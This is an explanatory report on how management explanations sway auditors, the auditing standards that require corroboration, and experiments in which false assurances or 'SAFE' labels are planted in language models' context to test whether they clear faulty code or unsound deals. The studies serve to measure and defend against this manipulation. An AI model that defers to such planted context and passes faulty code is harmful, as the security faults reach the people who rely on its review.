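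Aghazadeh suggests two possible explanations. The weak company may have left auditors more uncertain, so they looked to the confident controller for reassurance, or its many warning signs may have overloaded them, so they fell back on a rule of thumb. Joe prefers "ironic process theory", which holds that trying to ignore something keeps it in mind. On this account, auditors know they should discount a controller's confidence and try hardest to do so at risky clients, so it influences them more there.

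According to Amble, Joe also argues that auditors can't have been treating confidence as a sign of competence, because a high-risk company is one whose competence is in doubt. That argument isn't conclusive. Nearly every controller at a well-run company knows the inventory, so confidence adds little information. At a badly run company only some do, and an auditor may hope to identify them by their confidence. That would be reasonable if controllers had no reason to bluff, but the weak company's concern about forecasts gave its controller one.

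That detail also suggests that a visible motive provides only limited protection. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, a motive made auditors doubt the explanation, but in Aghazadeh's, the company where the controller's confidence swayed auditors had a similar motive. The two results are compatible, because auditors may start with less trust in a company that has a motive and still regain some of it when its controller sounds certain. However, Aghazadeh combined the motive with several other weaknesses, so the experiment can't isolate the motive's effect. The facts of the case also supported a wide range of inventory values, so the auditors who responded to the controller's confident tone did not necessarily accept a wrong figure.

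Open pressure can put auditors on their guard without making them investigate further. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes a study of auditors who faced client-service pressure, for instance from a senior partner telling them that the client would complete a satisfaction survey. Auditors under strong pressure recognized a client's confident language as an attempt to persuade them, but only those under weaker pressure responded to it by seeking stronger evidence.

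Difficult clients have a similar effect. The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* (2025) describes four studies by Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus on how auditors respond to clients who reply slowly, provide disorganized evidence, are hard to reach or behave aggressively. Auditors, especially younger ones, rated such clients as riskier but examined them less closely. Ricci attributes this to anxiety about following up. The gap between judgment and action shrank when auditors did not have to deal with the client directly, which fits his explanation.

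Experienced client managers seem to know that auditors may not act on their suspicions. In one experiment, managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They correctly expected that this would discourage scrutiny even though it looked suspicious.

These auditors remained suspicious rather than accepting an innocent explanation, but they did not act on their suspicions, much as a model can reach a correct finding in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer. Training them to notice warning signs would not help much, since they already did.

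### Diversions and the missing sound cases

Many of these experiments can't show whether explanations make auditors worse at telling real problems from false alarms or only less willing to flag problems. The auditors who heard excuses were judging misstatements that had already been found, and Aghazadeh's case had no right answer. Glover and colleagues measured changes to an audit plan, which auditors might make because they recognize a faulty account or because they have become more cautious in general.

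Even the effect of a visible motive is hard to interpret. If companies with a motive misstate their results more often, testing those companies more will help auditors distinguish between companies, but not between true and false explanations from companies that all have the same motive.

An auditor who ignored management would lose useful information. In a 1991 experiment by Bedard and Biggs, which Luippold summarizes, auditors received a complete statement from management, an incomplete one or none. Those with the complete statement scored 73% on a measure of audit quality, and those with the incomplete one scored 32%. A fair test of explanations therefore has to include helpful ones.

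Luippold's experiment let auditors flag sound accounts as well as faulty ones, so it comes closer than most to separating how well they tell the two apart from how readily they flag accounts. Seventy-six auditors, with an average of four years' experience, carried out analytical procedures on Flexpack, a fictitious cardboard-box maker. The company had understated staff pay by about $450,000, spreading the error over several accounts, and would otherwise have missed analysts' earnings forecast.

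Luippold varied two tactics that management might use to draw attention away from pay. In some files, management mentioned that the person responsible for long-term assets had left and the replacement had very little accounting experience. In some files, the long-term asset accounts also contained two easy errors of about $450,000 each, which canceled out and did not affect profit. The remark about the replacement can be true, and it gives the auditor a good reason to look somewhere else. Unlike a justification, it offers no reason for the odd pay figures.

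| What the file contained | Auditors who found the pay error | The same, among auditors who flagged fewer than five sound areas | Average number of areas flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 2.4 |
| Easy errors only | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 3.0 |
| Remark only, pointing to sound accounts | 5 of 21 (24%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3.1 |
| Remark pointing to the easy errors | 8 of 17 (47%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 3.2 |

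The 7% detection rate depends on leaving some auditors out. Luippold excluded those who flagged five or more sound areas because an auditor who lists enough accounts will eventually hit the right one, and an audit team has limited time to follow up. That concern about false alarms is fair, but the exclusion removed six of the 21 auditors whom management had pointed toward sound accounts, and four of those six had found the pay error. Among all 21, the detection rate was 24%, not far below the 32% for auditors who faced neither tactic.

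Luippold also used a score that gave auditors full credit for finding the pay error and reduced it for each sound area they flagged. The average was 0.04 for auditors whom management directed to sound accounts, 0.19 for those who faced neither tactic, and 0.27 for those directed to the easy errors. The difference between 0.04 and 0.27 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0.04 and 0.19 was not. The experiment therefore gives evidence that directing auditors to sound accounts works better for management than directing them to errors, but weaker evidence that it works better than saying nothing. *Managing audits to manage earnings*, the journal version by Luippold, Kida and colleagues (2015), reports the same order for detection across the three groups.

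The difference may arise because auditors treat what they find in one area as evidence about the rest. If the accounts with the inexperienced bookkeeper turn out to be sound, the others may seem safe too. This inference is weak, because careful records of buildings and machinery are poor evidence of whether someone has understated pay to meet a forecast. If the auditors find errors where management has already admitted a risk, they may examine everything else more closely. The easy errors alone had no such effect, since auditors who encountered them without the remark found the pay error exactly as often as those who faced neither tactic.

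The auditors whom management directed to sound accounts were no less willing to flag problems. They listed about as many areas as the other groups and spent an average of 62 minutes on the task, compared with 35 minutes for those who faced neither tactic. If the diversion harmed them, it made them worse at telling misstated accounts from sound ones, because they worked longer and flagged at least as much without finding the pay error more often. This is only suggestive, because the times varied greatly between auditors and the groups were small. Every file also contained the pay error, so the experiment can't show how often these auditors would have suspected correct pay accounts.

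## What must auditors do before they rely on an explanation, and does it help?

When a figure differs significantly from what an auditor expected, the auditor normally can't rely on management's explanation alone and has to look for other evidence. This rule appears in both the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standards, which apply to audits of public companies in the United States, and the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and many other countries use.

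The American standard has not changed significantly since 1989, according to *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* (Bramwell, 2024). The standard was in place before the experiments in which auditors accepted poorly supported explanations, so a missing rule can't explain those results, at least among American auditors.

### From an expectation to further work

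The PCAOB's *AS 2305* covers substantive analytical procedures, the comparisons that auditors use as direct evidence about an account. The auditor first forms an expectation, which can be based on earlier periods, budgets, industry figures, other accounts or nonfinancial data such as the number of employees. For the foundry, the expectation is the contract's $192,000 a year. The auditor must also consider where the data came from, including whether the source was independent of the people responsible for the amount. A contract from the company's lawyer is a better basis than a payment schedule the clerk drew up.

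The expectation must be precise enough for a possible material misstatement to stand out. Suppose the manufacturer pays all its suppliers a total of $9.6 million a year. The extra $48,000 is 0.5% of that, which ordinary variation could easily hide. If the company had also failed to pay another supplier $48,000, the two errors would cancel out in the total. But the same payment doubles the expected figure for the foundry's own account in one quarter. AS 2305 therefore favors monthly amounts over annual ones and comparisons by location or line of business over company-wide ones.

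An expectation is useless if it comes from the figure it is supposed to test. An auditor who starts with the ledger's $240,000 and makes a few adjustments will find little difference to explain. A 2024 PCAOB proposal to replace AS 2305, *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, would have barred auditors from basing expectations on the company's own amount, which the board called "circular auditing".

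While planning the comparison, the auditor also decides how large a difference to accept without investigating. This threshold depends mainly on materiality, with an allowance for small misstatements that could add up to a large one. The international standard includes the same step, as shown in the UK and Ireland edition from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. Setting the threshold early helps because an auditor who has already heard a good explanation may be tempted to decide that the difference was small anyway. But a threshold also lets some errors through. If the manufacturer's auditor had set it at $100,000, the auditor would have accepted the difference without needing the clerk's note.

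Above the threshold, the auditor asks management what happened. The IAASB's *ISA 520* requires the auditor to make that inquiry, obtain "appropriate audit evidence relevant to management's responses", and perform other procedures as necessary. Under AS 2305, management's responses "should ordinarily be corroborated with other evidential matter". This is slightly looser because "ordinarily" allows exceptions, although the PCAOB's general standard on evidence, discussed below, allows far fewer.

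AS 2305 also suggests that auditors reconsider how they formed the expectation. This is sensible, since an auditor may have misread the contract, but it can lead the auditor to accept an explanation without corroborating it. If the auditor raises the expected figure to $240,000 because the clerk mentioned an amendment, the difference disappears and there seems to be nothing left to corroborate, even though the new figure rests on the clerk's word. An auditor can avoid this by asking the same questions about the source of the new figure as about that of the old one.

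If nobody can explain the difference, the auditor has to perform other procedures to find out whether it is a misstatement, and should consider that an unexplained difference may mean a higher risk of one. The PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, covers the case where management has an explanation but no support for it, which AS 2305 does not describe separately. When sources conflict, or the auditor doubts the reliability of information, the auditor should do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

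In the foundry's case, the auditor could ask for the amendment and write to the foundry about the contract terms. The auditor could also test the clerk's explanation using only the ledger. The clerk wrote that the amendment brought the next instalment forward, so the foundry should not receive that instalment again in the following quarter. If the ledger shows another ordinary payment of $48,000 that quarter, the clerk's explanation is doubtful, even though it sounded reasonable.

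When a comparison like this is the main test of an important figure, the auditor should document the expectation, the result, and any further procedures they performed because of a significant difference. A reviewer can then see whether the auditor did anything after hearing the explanation.

Auditors take these steps only if they see a difference. AS 2305 warns that managers who override the company's controls can adjust the accounts until the usual relationships hold, so analytical procedures alone are poorly suited to detecting fraud. For significant risks, these procedures alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence.

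### Why independent evidence counts for more

Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence only from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Asking company personnel is never enough by itself to reduce the risk of error in an important assertion to an appropriately low level.

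The likelihood ratio explains most of this ranking. The clerk's note reduced suspicion only from 24% to 23%, while the amendment alone reduced it to 3%. Suppose ten colleagues also reassured the auditor, and each was as likely as the clerk to do so, whether or not the suspicion was correct. Even if they answered independently, suspicion would fall only to about 15%. If they were repeating what the clerk had told them, it would not fall any further. AS 1105 likewise states that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality.

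Inquiry is more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of ISA 500, states that inquiry "may even produce evidence of a misstatement", but alone it ordinarily does not provide sufficient evidence that there is none. Few clerks would admit to paying an invoice twice if they hadn't, so an admission is strong evidence, while a denial is weak evidence, like the clerk's note. The standard also treats missing information, such as management's refusal to provide a requested statement, as audit evidence.

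A document's value also depends on how it reaches the auditor. If the foundry emails an amendment to the clerk and the clerk forwards it, the document comes from an outside source, but the person under suspicion has handled it. Under a new paragraph in AS 1105, an auditor who receives electronic information this way should understand where the company got it and how the company handled it, then test either whether anyone at the company modified it or the controls that should prevent modification. A confirmation avoids the problem because the outside party writes directly to the auditor.

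A source that is independent of the company may still have a stake in the answer. The foundry received an extra $48,000 and may want to keep it, and it might even have an arrangement with the clerk. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the new international standard on fraud, lists suppliers among the outside parties who may collude with employees. AS 1105 covers a related problem with specialists the company engages, such as appraisers. The more the company can influence a specialist's judgment, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence about that specialist's work must be.

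Auditors still don't have to treat every document as a possible forgery. Under AS 1105 they need not be experts in authentication, and under ISA 240 (Revised) they need not perform procedures designed specifically to look for fakes. But they must investigate if something suggests that a document is not authentic or that somebody has changed its terms without telling them. Examples in ISA 240 (Revised) include duplicated serial numbers, an unusual font, and an electronic file last edited after it was supposedly final. An amendment to the foundry's contract with an editing date after the second payment would fit the last example. The auditor could then ask the foundry directly for its copy.

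### The new fraud standard

The IAASB revised ISA 240 partly because its earlier wording could encourage trust. Under the old version, auditors had to remain skeptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty, but they could accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the board removed both passages, the first because reminding auditors of past honesty might unintentionally weaken their skepticism. Auditors could still accept documents as genuine under ISA 200, a more general standard, so removing the second passage changed the emphasis more than the rule.

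The change that told auditors to set aside a manager's record is easier to defend as a correction for auditors who give past experience too much weight than as a claim that past experience is not evidence. In Bayesian terms, years of honest answers make it more likely that the next answer will be honest. But an auditor may have accepted many of those answers without checking them, which makes them weak evidence of honesty. A manager who plans to deceive an auditor once also has good reason to be truthful until then.

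Auditors must also now design and perform their responses to fraud risks without favoring evidence that may corroborate management's assertions or excluding evidence that may contradict them. Both biases would favor management. The IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), describes the rule more symmetrically, as a ban on favoring either corroborating or contradictory evidence. That reading fits calibrated doubt better, because an auditor who looked only for signs that the clerk was lying could overlook a genuine amendment.

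The standard also requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers, whether they come from management, internal auditors or other employees. This gives them a reason to ask the clerk and the supervisor separately. The standard is less strict about corroborating management's answers about fraud. Its accompanying guidance notes that management is often best placed to commit fraud, but says only that the auditor "may determine it necessary" to corroborate its responses. The ISA 520 rule on explanations for a significant gap in an analytical procedure is therefore firmer than the rule on a manager's general assurance that there has been no fraud.

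One example in ISA 240 (Revised) closely matches the finding that auditors often rate difficult clients as riskier but examine them less closely. Managers obstruct an audit team's access to records and people, and the partner in charge thinks they may be concealing something. The partner reminds the team not to accept less than persuasive evidence and informs those who oversee management. In a second example, the partner brings in more experienced staff to deal with the difficult managers. This may work better if Ricci is right that anxiety about following up causes the problem, since a reminder doesn't spare junior staff an unpleasant conversation.

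If the auditor identifies a misstatement due to fraud, the standard requires the auditor to reassess how reliable management's statements and the evidence already obtained are. For the manufacturer, that would mean re-examining the clerk's other payments. But this duty applies only if the auditor recognizes the misstatement as fraud, so an excuse the auditor believes can prevent the wider review. Auditors must also look into suspected fraud, although the first step is to ask the appropriate level of management about it.

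Before finishing, the auditor must evaluate whether the original assessment of fraud risk still holds and whether the evidence is sufficient. This gives the auditor another chance to notice that several explanations, each acceptable when it was given, depend on the same person.

### Which rules apply now

ISA 240 (Revised) applies to periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will first be audited under it for 2027. The dates for the American standards come from a PCAOB list, except the date for the new paragraph on electronic information, which comes from a PCAOB (2025) release.

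| Standard | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AS 2305 | Substantive analytical procedures | Current version covers fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024 |
| AS 1105 | Audit evidence | Latest amendments cover fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 |
| ISA 500 | Audit evidence | In force, with a draft replacement open for comment |
| ISA 520 | Analytical procedures | In force, with a draft replacement open for comment |
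| ISA 240 (Revised) | Fraud | Covers periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026 |

As of late November 2026, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* no longer lists the proposal to replace AS 2305 among the board's current projects, although the board may take up more of its older standards later. The board is reviewing its fraud standard and considering whether to align it with ISA 240 (Revised). Its staff also plan guidance on auditors' use of AI.

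The draft international standards would tighten several of the steps above, according to the Australian standard-setter's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). Auditors would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement. The threshold for investigation could not exceed performance materiality, a limit that auditors set below overall materiality to allow for errors they miss. Auditors would have to investigate any difference above that threshold until they could determine whether a misstatement exists, and a plausible answer alone would not settle that.

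Auditors must currently "consider" the relevance and reliability of information. The draft of ISA 500 would require them to evaluate both, and it includes authenticity, credibility and absence of bias among the attributes of reliability. Information would become audit evidence only after the auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so the clerk's note would not yet be evidence when the auditor first read it. The draft amendments would also remove the remaining language in ISA 200 about accepting records as genuine.

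The IAASB is taking comments until December 15, 2026 (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026), and aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). Auditors would then have about 18 months before the new rules applied, so the current versions of ISA 500 and ISA 520 will probably govern audits until at least 2029.

### Compliance and aids to skepticism

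Trompeter and Wright (2010), in *The World Has Changed—Have Analytical Procedure Practices?*, found that up to a third of auditors may not always follow the rule to corroborate management's explanations. This figure counts an auditor who occasionally skips the step for a minor difference the same as one who regularly skips it. Practice may also have changed since the study.

Some failures happen before anyone asks for an explanation, and a rule about corroboration does little to prevent them. Bramwell reports that when the PCAOB proposed replacing AS 2305 in 2024, its chair complained that auditors were failing to set precise expectations or thresholds. Almost any balance looks reasonable against a vague expectation, and without a threshold the auditor can wait to hear from management before deciding whether the difference needed investigating.

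One remedy is to form the expectation before looking at the client's balance. An auditor who has written down $192,000 before opening the ledger cannot unconsciously fit the estimate to the ledger's $240,000. This keeps the estimate independent of the balance, but the auditor still has to judge the clerk's note once the gap appears.

Another remedy is for auditors to write out why an explanation might be wrong. In *Explanation and Counterexplanation during Audit Analytical Review* (Koonce, 1992), auditors considered a possible cause of an unexpected change in a company's figures. They thought the cause more likely after writing out why it might be right, but became less convinced after writing out why it might be wrong. An auditor who documents management's explanation in detail may therefore become more convinced of it without learning anything new.

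A counter-explanation can also weaken belief in a true explanation, so this result doesn't show that the exercise helps auditors tell true explanations from false ones. The exercise may be more useful for suggesting what to check. An auditor who writes "the clerk may have paid the same invoice twice" has a specific alternative to the amendment, and the two explanations predict different payments in the next quarter.

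In work by Ballou, a decision aid reduced wrongful acceptance of explanations, but review notes increased it. Review notes are a senior auditor's written comments on a junior's working papers, and firms rely on them partly to catch weak evidence. If review notes can make auditors more accepting, adding a second reader is not a sufficient safeguard, and it also matters what that reader asks the first one to do.

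### The penalty for finding nothing

Auditors spend time following up a doubt, and whoever evaluates them usually knows how it turned out. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) found that evaluators penalize auditors who were appropriately skeptical but did not find a misstatement. This is an outcome effect, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues replicated the finding in 2019 and tried to remove the effect but failed.

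In the foundry example, 1,172 accounts had an extra payment and a plausible explanation, and 902 of them were sound. An auditor who investigated all 1,172, as the rules require for significant differences, would find no misstatement 77% of the time, even with perfect follow-up. An evaluator who rewarded only discoveries would mark the auditor down in those cases, although the doubt was justified. A colleague who accepted every explanation would finish sooner, and in most of the 270 misstated accounts, people might never learn that the explanation was false.

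## Do language models clear faulty cases when the context says all is well?

To test how false notes affect a model's verdicts, Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Each pair contained a function with a real security fault and the same function after programmers had repaired it. A model that reads the code well should flag the first and clear the second.

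### False notes about program code

Liu and Gao wrote an analyser, a program that examines code by fixed rules. For each risky operation in a function, it noted which safety checks always ran before it and which were missing. They then falsified some of the notes. In faulty functions, they replaced the warning about the missing check with an assurance that the check was there. In repaired functions, they added a false warning that a check was missing.

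A reader could refute the false notes by reading the function. According to the false note for one function from gpac, a multimedia program, line 12 checks that a number is not negative. But that line only exits the function and returns an error code.

The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations (a model with a particular setting, such as written reasoning on or off) from four Chinese companies. These are the results for the first four configurations, with false notes set against true notes about the same operations:

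| Configuration | Faulty functions flagged, true notes | Faulty functions flagged, false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

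With false assurances, deepseek-chat stopped flagging ten of the 83 faulty functions and flagged one it had missed without them, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It cleared eight of those ten and gave no verdict on the other two. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger but not statistically significant, because Liu and Gao ran this slow model on only 29 of the faulty functions. The other two configurations barely changed.

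Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They significantly improved it for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash, apparently because the alarm led the models to look for the check, which was present.

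The comparison with true notes overstates how often the false assurance overrode detections that the model would have made without notes. On a faulty function, the true notes help the model by warning about the missing check. For deepseek-chat, they raised detection by about 6 points over having no notes, although that gain was not significant. If the gain holds for these 83 functions, the false assurance lowered detection by only about 5 points compared with no notes, and the other 5 or 6 points of the drop come from losing a useful warning.

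Still, the loss looks like a loss of discrimination between faulty and repaired functions. If an analyser always reports that the check is present, its note is true for the repaired function and false for the faulty one. On the figures above, deepseek-chat would then flag 64% of the faulty functions and at most 33% of the repaired ones, for a d′ of about 0.8. When the notes for both were true, it flagged 75% of the faulty functions, for a d′ of about 1.1. The calculation is rough because the two percentages come from partly different sets of functions.

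### Measuring deference

A fall in detection is a poor measure of how much weight a model gives a note, because it depends on how readily the model flags code without one. Without notes, deepseek-chat flagged 36% of all functions and deepseek-flash flagged 69%, though both had a d′ of about 0.5. A model that already flags almost everything cannot flag much more in response to a false alarm, however much weight it gives the note.

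Liu and Gao therefore measured deference, meaning how far false notes move verdicts toward what the notes claim:

shift toward assurances = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on faulty functions

shift toward alarms = P(faulty | false alarm) − P(faulty | true notes), on repaired functions

asymmetry = shift toward assurances − shift toward alarms

Here P is the share of functions that receive the verdict. A shift of 0 means the false notes had the same effect as the true ones, and a negative shift means verdicts moved away from the claim. In the first four configurations, false assurances shifted verdicts toward "safe" by 0.03 on average. False alarms produced a shift of −0.10, so the models flagged fewer repaired functions than they did with true notes. The asymmetry was therefore 0.03 − (−0.10) = 0.13.

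Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the data from those four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before running the next seven models. The prediction held. The shifts were 0.11 and −0.06, and the asymmetry before rounding was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. The asymmetry was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged 79% of functions when the notes were true, and neither kind of false note changed that rate much. Liu and Gao published the prediction only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't verify that it was written first.

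A positive asymmetry could mean that models trust assurances more than alarms, as Liu and Gao interpret it. But because both shifts here are toward more "safe" verdicts, the asymmetry would also be positive if false notes of any kind made models a little more inclined to answer "safe". The text of the answers favors Liu and Gao's interpretation, since most of the models disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances.

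The size of the effect also varies from sample to sample. When Liu and Gao ran deepseek-chat on 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered detection by only 6 points, which was not significant. Detection by qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, fell from 89% to 78%. When they pooled all their samples, detection dropped by 8 points for each model. Out of 290 faulty functions, deepseek-chat missed 40 that it had caught without the assurances and caught 16 that it had missed. They hadn't planned this pooled analysis, but 8 points is probably a better estimate for these two models than the first sample's drop of 11 points for deepseek-chat and near-zero change for qwen-plus.

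The prompt's wording affects how far this result applies elsewhere. It described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so the person requesting the audit had vouched for the notes. A model that accepted a false note was therefore partly following its instructions, even though the code contradicted the note. Models might give less weight to a programmer's unsupported remark.

The models also received each function alone, usually with written reasoning switched off or set low. A reviewer that can open other files and reason at length might catch more of the false notes. But false statements in real projects may be harder to refute than a note that cites an irrelevant line.

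### Claims that the model could not check

In Liu and Gao's experiment, the evidence against the note was always in the context. Balakavi instead studied cases where a sales representative's claims contradict company records that the model hasn't seen. Balakavi used 100 sales calls from CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that Salesforce researchers built from synthetic business data. For each call, the model decides whether the deal can go ahead and, if not, what is wrong with it. For example, the order may exceed the customer's budget, or installation may take too long.

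In 31 deals, the representative called the budget or timeline acceptable although the records showed otherwise. Each of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, cleared 27 to 30 of these deals (87% to 97%). With so few deals, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for the lowest rate runs from 71% to 95%.

Balakavi concludes that the representative persuaded the models, and points out that only three of the 35 budget and timeline failures came without any claim from the representative. But the representative made similar claims in deals without these failures. The representative called the timeline feasible in all 100 calls, so that claim was no evidence of which timelines were feasible. The representative also said that the order fit the budget in 19 of the 23 over-budget deals (83%) and in 57 of the other 77 (74%). That claim should have raised the probability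 that the order was over budget from 23% to 25%.

A model that ignored the representative might still have cleared all of these deals. Most orders were within budget and most timelines were feasible, so without a price list, "acceptable" was the better guess on both points. Models also got no credit for leaving a point open. The misled rates therefore show that models clear deals based on a transcript that can't establish whether they are acceptable, but not that the representative's words caused them to do so or that they gave up a suspicion they already had.

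When Balakavi added the company's records to the context, the models stopped believing the representative. GPT-4o, an older model, included all the correct faults in its answer for 68 of the 100 calls, up from 56, but it also found faults that weren't there more often. It cleared only 6 of the 20 sound deals, down from 15 with the transcript alone.

Claude Sonnet 5 did better in a related test where it had the price catalog in its context and filled in a short form for each deal. It judged the budget correctly in 16 of 19 cases and the timeline in 7 of 10, and found fault with only one of 18 sound deals. It had cleared 30 of the 31 deals with contradicted claims when it saw only the transcript. Much of the problem therefore seems to be missing evidence, at least for this model, although the form may have helped too.

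Balakavi's employer sells sales software built on the paper's recommended remedy, which is to have ordinary code compare the figures. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the results, although the paper also reports a test in which Balakavi's prediction failed.

### Fraudulent disclosures with and without corrected figures

Company filings have the same difficulty, because the facts that would expose a misleading passage are often outside the passage. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, collected disclosures from 84 companies whose accounts had led to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They gave eight models 294 misleading passages, mostly management's discussion of the company's results, and asked whether each was misleading. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering caught 25%, and the other seven, including GPT-5.5 at 4%, caught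 between 4% and 10%.

In a second task, the models received management's account of the company's performance, along with the company's original and restated figures. They had to decide whether the account correctly explained the change in the figures. It never did, and the models recognized this in 97% to 100% of the 34 cases.

The benchmark can't establish that models believe management until they see contrary evidence and then judge well, because every case in both tasks was faulty. A model that called everything misleading would have scored 100% on both. The answer to the second task is also easy to guess, because management wrote its account before the restatement and could hardly have explained why the figures later changed.

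For example, MQ Associates, a company that ran medical centers, first reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002 and later restated it as a loss of $3.7 million. The models read an account from management that compared growth in the number of centers with growth in the market between 1997 and 2000. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model both rejected this account because it covered the wrong years. Neither identified the actual cause, which was that the company had set aside too little for bills it would not collect in full.

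The low scores on the first task are also hard to interpret, because many of the passages contained no sign of the fraud. A passage from the Tribune Company reported that revenue had risen by 2%, or $131 million, in 2002 and credited its publishing and broadcasting businesses, among others. The SEC alleged that two of the company's newspapers had inflated their circulation figures, but the passage did not mention those figures. The DeepSeek model called the passage straightforward. A human reader who saw only this passage would probably have agreed, and most passages like it in real filings are honest.

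Some of the successes were lucky. A passage from Premier Financial Bancorp listed $332 million in loans but only $62 million in total assets, which is impossible because total assets include loans. Both models flagged the passage for that reason. The actual fraud involved fictitious loans and hidden losses, and the models might have missed it if the figures had added up.

One of the failures resembles the way a good explanation makes an auditor less suspicious. GPT-5.5 was also given the MQ Associates passage without the restated figures. It called the passage balanced, partly because the company admitted that its centers had grown more slowly than the market. A company can admit one weakness and still hide another. But DeepSeek's model flagged the same passage, and a single case can't show that such admissions generally make models less likely to flag a problem.

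### Code comments that changed nothing

False assurances do not reliably mislead language models. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of faulty code and had eight models review each one, first without comments and then with comments that falsely presented the code as safe or already reviewed. The comments did not significantly change any model's detection rate. The changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 5.

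With the comments added, the eight models together missed 48 faults they had found without them and found 53 they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95 of the 100 faults without comments and 94 with them. The individual results for the weaker models are less conclusive. Llama 3.3 lost 12 detections and gained 11, and that many changes in both directions could hide a real drop of several points. But the combined results make it unlikely that the average drop was as large as the 8 points Liu and Gao found in their pooled samples.

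Thornton's scoring may have hidden some failures. Thornton counted a fault as detected if the answer contained a keyword for that kind of fault, so an answer that repeated the comment's wording to dismiss the fault could count as a success. In a check of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments, Thornton found one that merely echoed the comment. The test also included no sound code, so if the comments made a model both more willing to flag code and worse at judging it, the two effects could have canceled out unnoticed.

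A DeepSeek model with the same name appears in both studies, although the company may have updated it in between. In Thornton's study its detection rate rose from 89% to 93% with misleading comments, and in Liu and Gao's it fell from 75% to 64% with false assurances. Part of this gap arises because Thornton compared misleading comments with no comments. On that basis, Liu and Gao's drop would be closer to 5 points.

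The faults in Thornton's code were also easier to find. Most pieces were 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained a single fault that ordinary analysis tools could detect. A comment is unlikely to mislead a model that recognizes the fault at once. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the three weakest models found only 53% to 72% of the faults when the code had no comments, and adding comments affected them no more than the others. The source of the claim may matter too. Thornton's comments came from whoever wrote the code, while Liu and Gao's notes came from a tool that the prompt described as exact.

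Comments can still affect models' diagnoses, despite the null result. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) tested models on faults planted in software that moves digital assets between blockchains. Leaving the original comments in place raised the share of correct diagnoses from 24% to 60%. The improvement came mainly where the comments described the missing check, so a model could name the fault by comparing the comment with the code or by repeating the comment. Comments that pointed toward a fault therefore had a large effect, unlike the comments in Thornton's study that pointed away from one, which had almost none. This fits Liu and Gao's finding that models look into claims that something is wrong, but not their finding that assurances mislead.

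### Reassurance that lowers every flag

Reassuring context can also make a model flag less code overall, whether or not the code is faulty. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pairs of faulty and repaired functions from the collection Liu and Gao used. They varied what the prompt said about the code's author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier check. Some prompts said that an automated security analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE", and others said it had marked the code "SAFE" but gave no reason for that assurance.

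Compared with a neutral prompt, the "SAFE" label lowered the share of faulty functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged by 12 percentage points, and the share that Qwen3 Coder flagged by 18. A milder statement, that the code had passed its security checks, lowered these shares by only 2 and 5 points. The "SAFE" label hardly affected GPT-5.2, but with the "VULNERABLE" label it flagged 9 points fewer faulty functions, as if treating the label as unreliable.

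Across all the models and kinds of context, a prompt change that raised the detection rate by 10 points typically raised the false-alarm rate by about 10 points too (fitted slope 0.994, 95% interval 0.916 to 1.073). Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob. The context mainly changed how willing the models were to flag a case and had little effect on how well they told faulty cases from sound ones.

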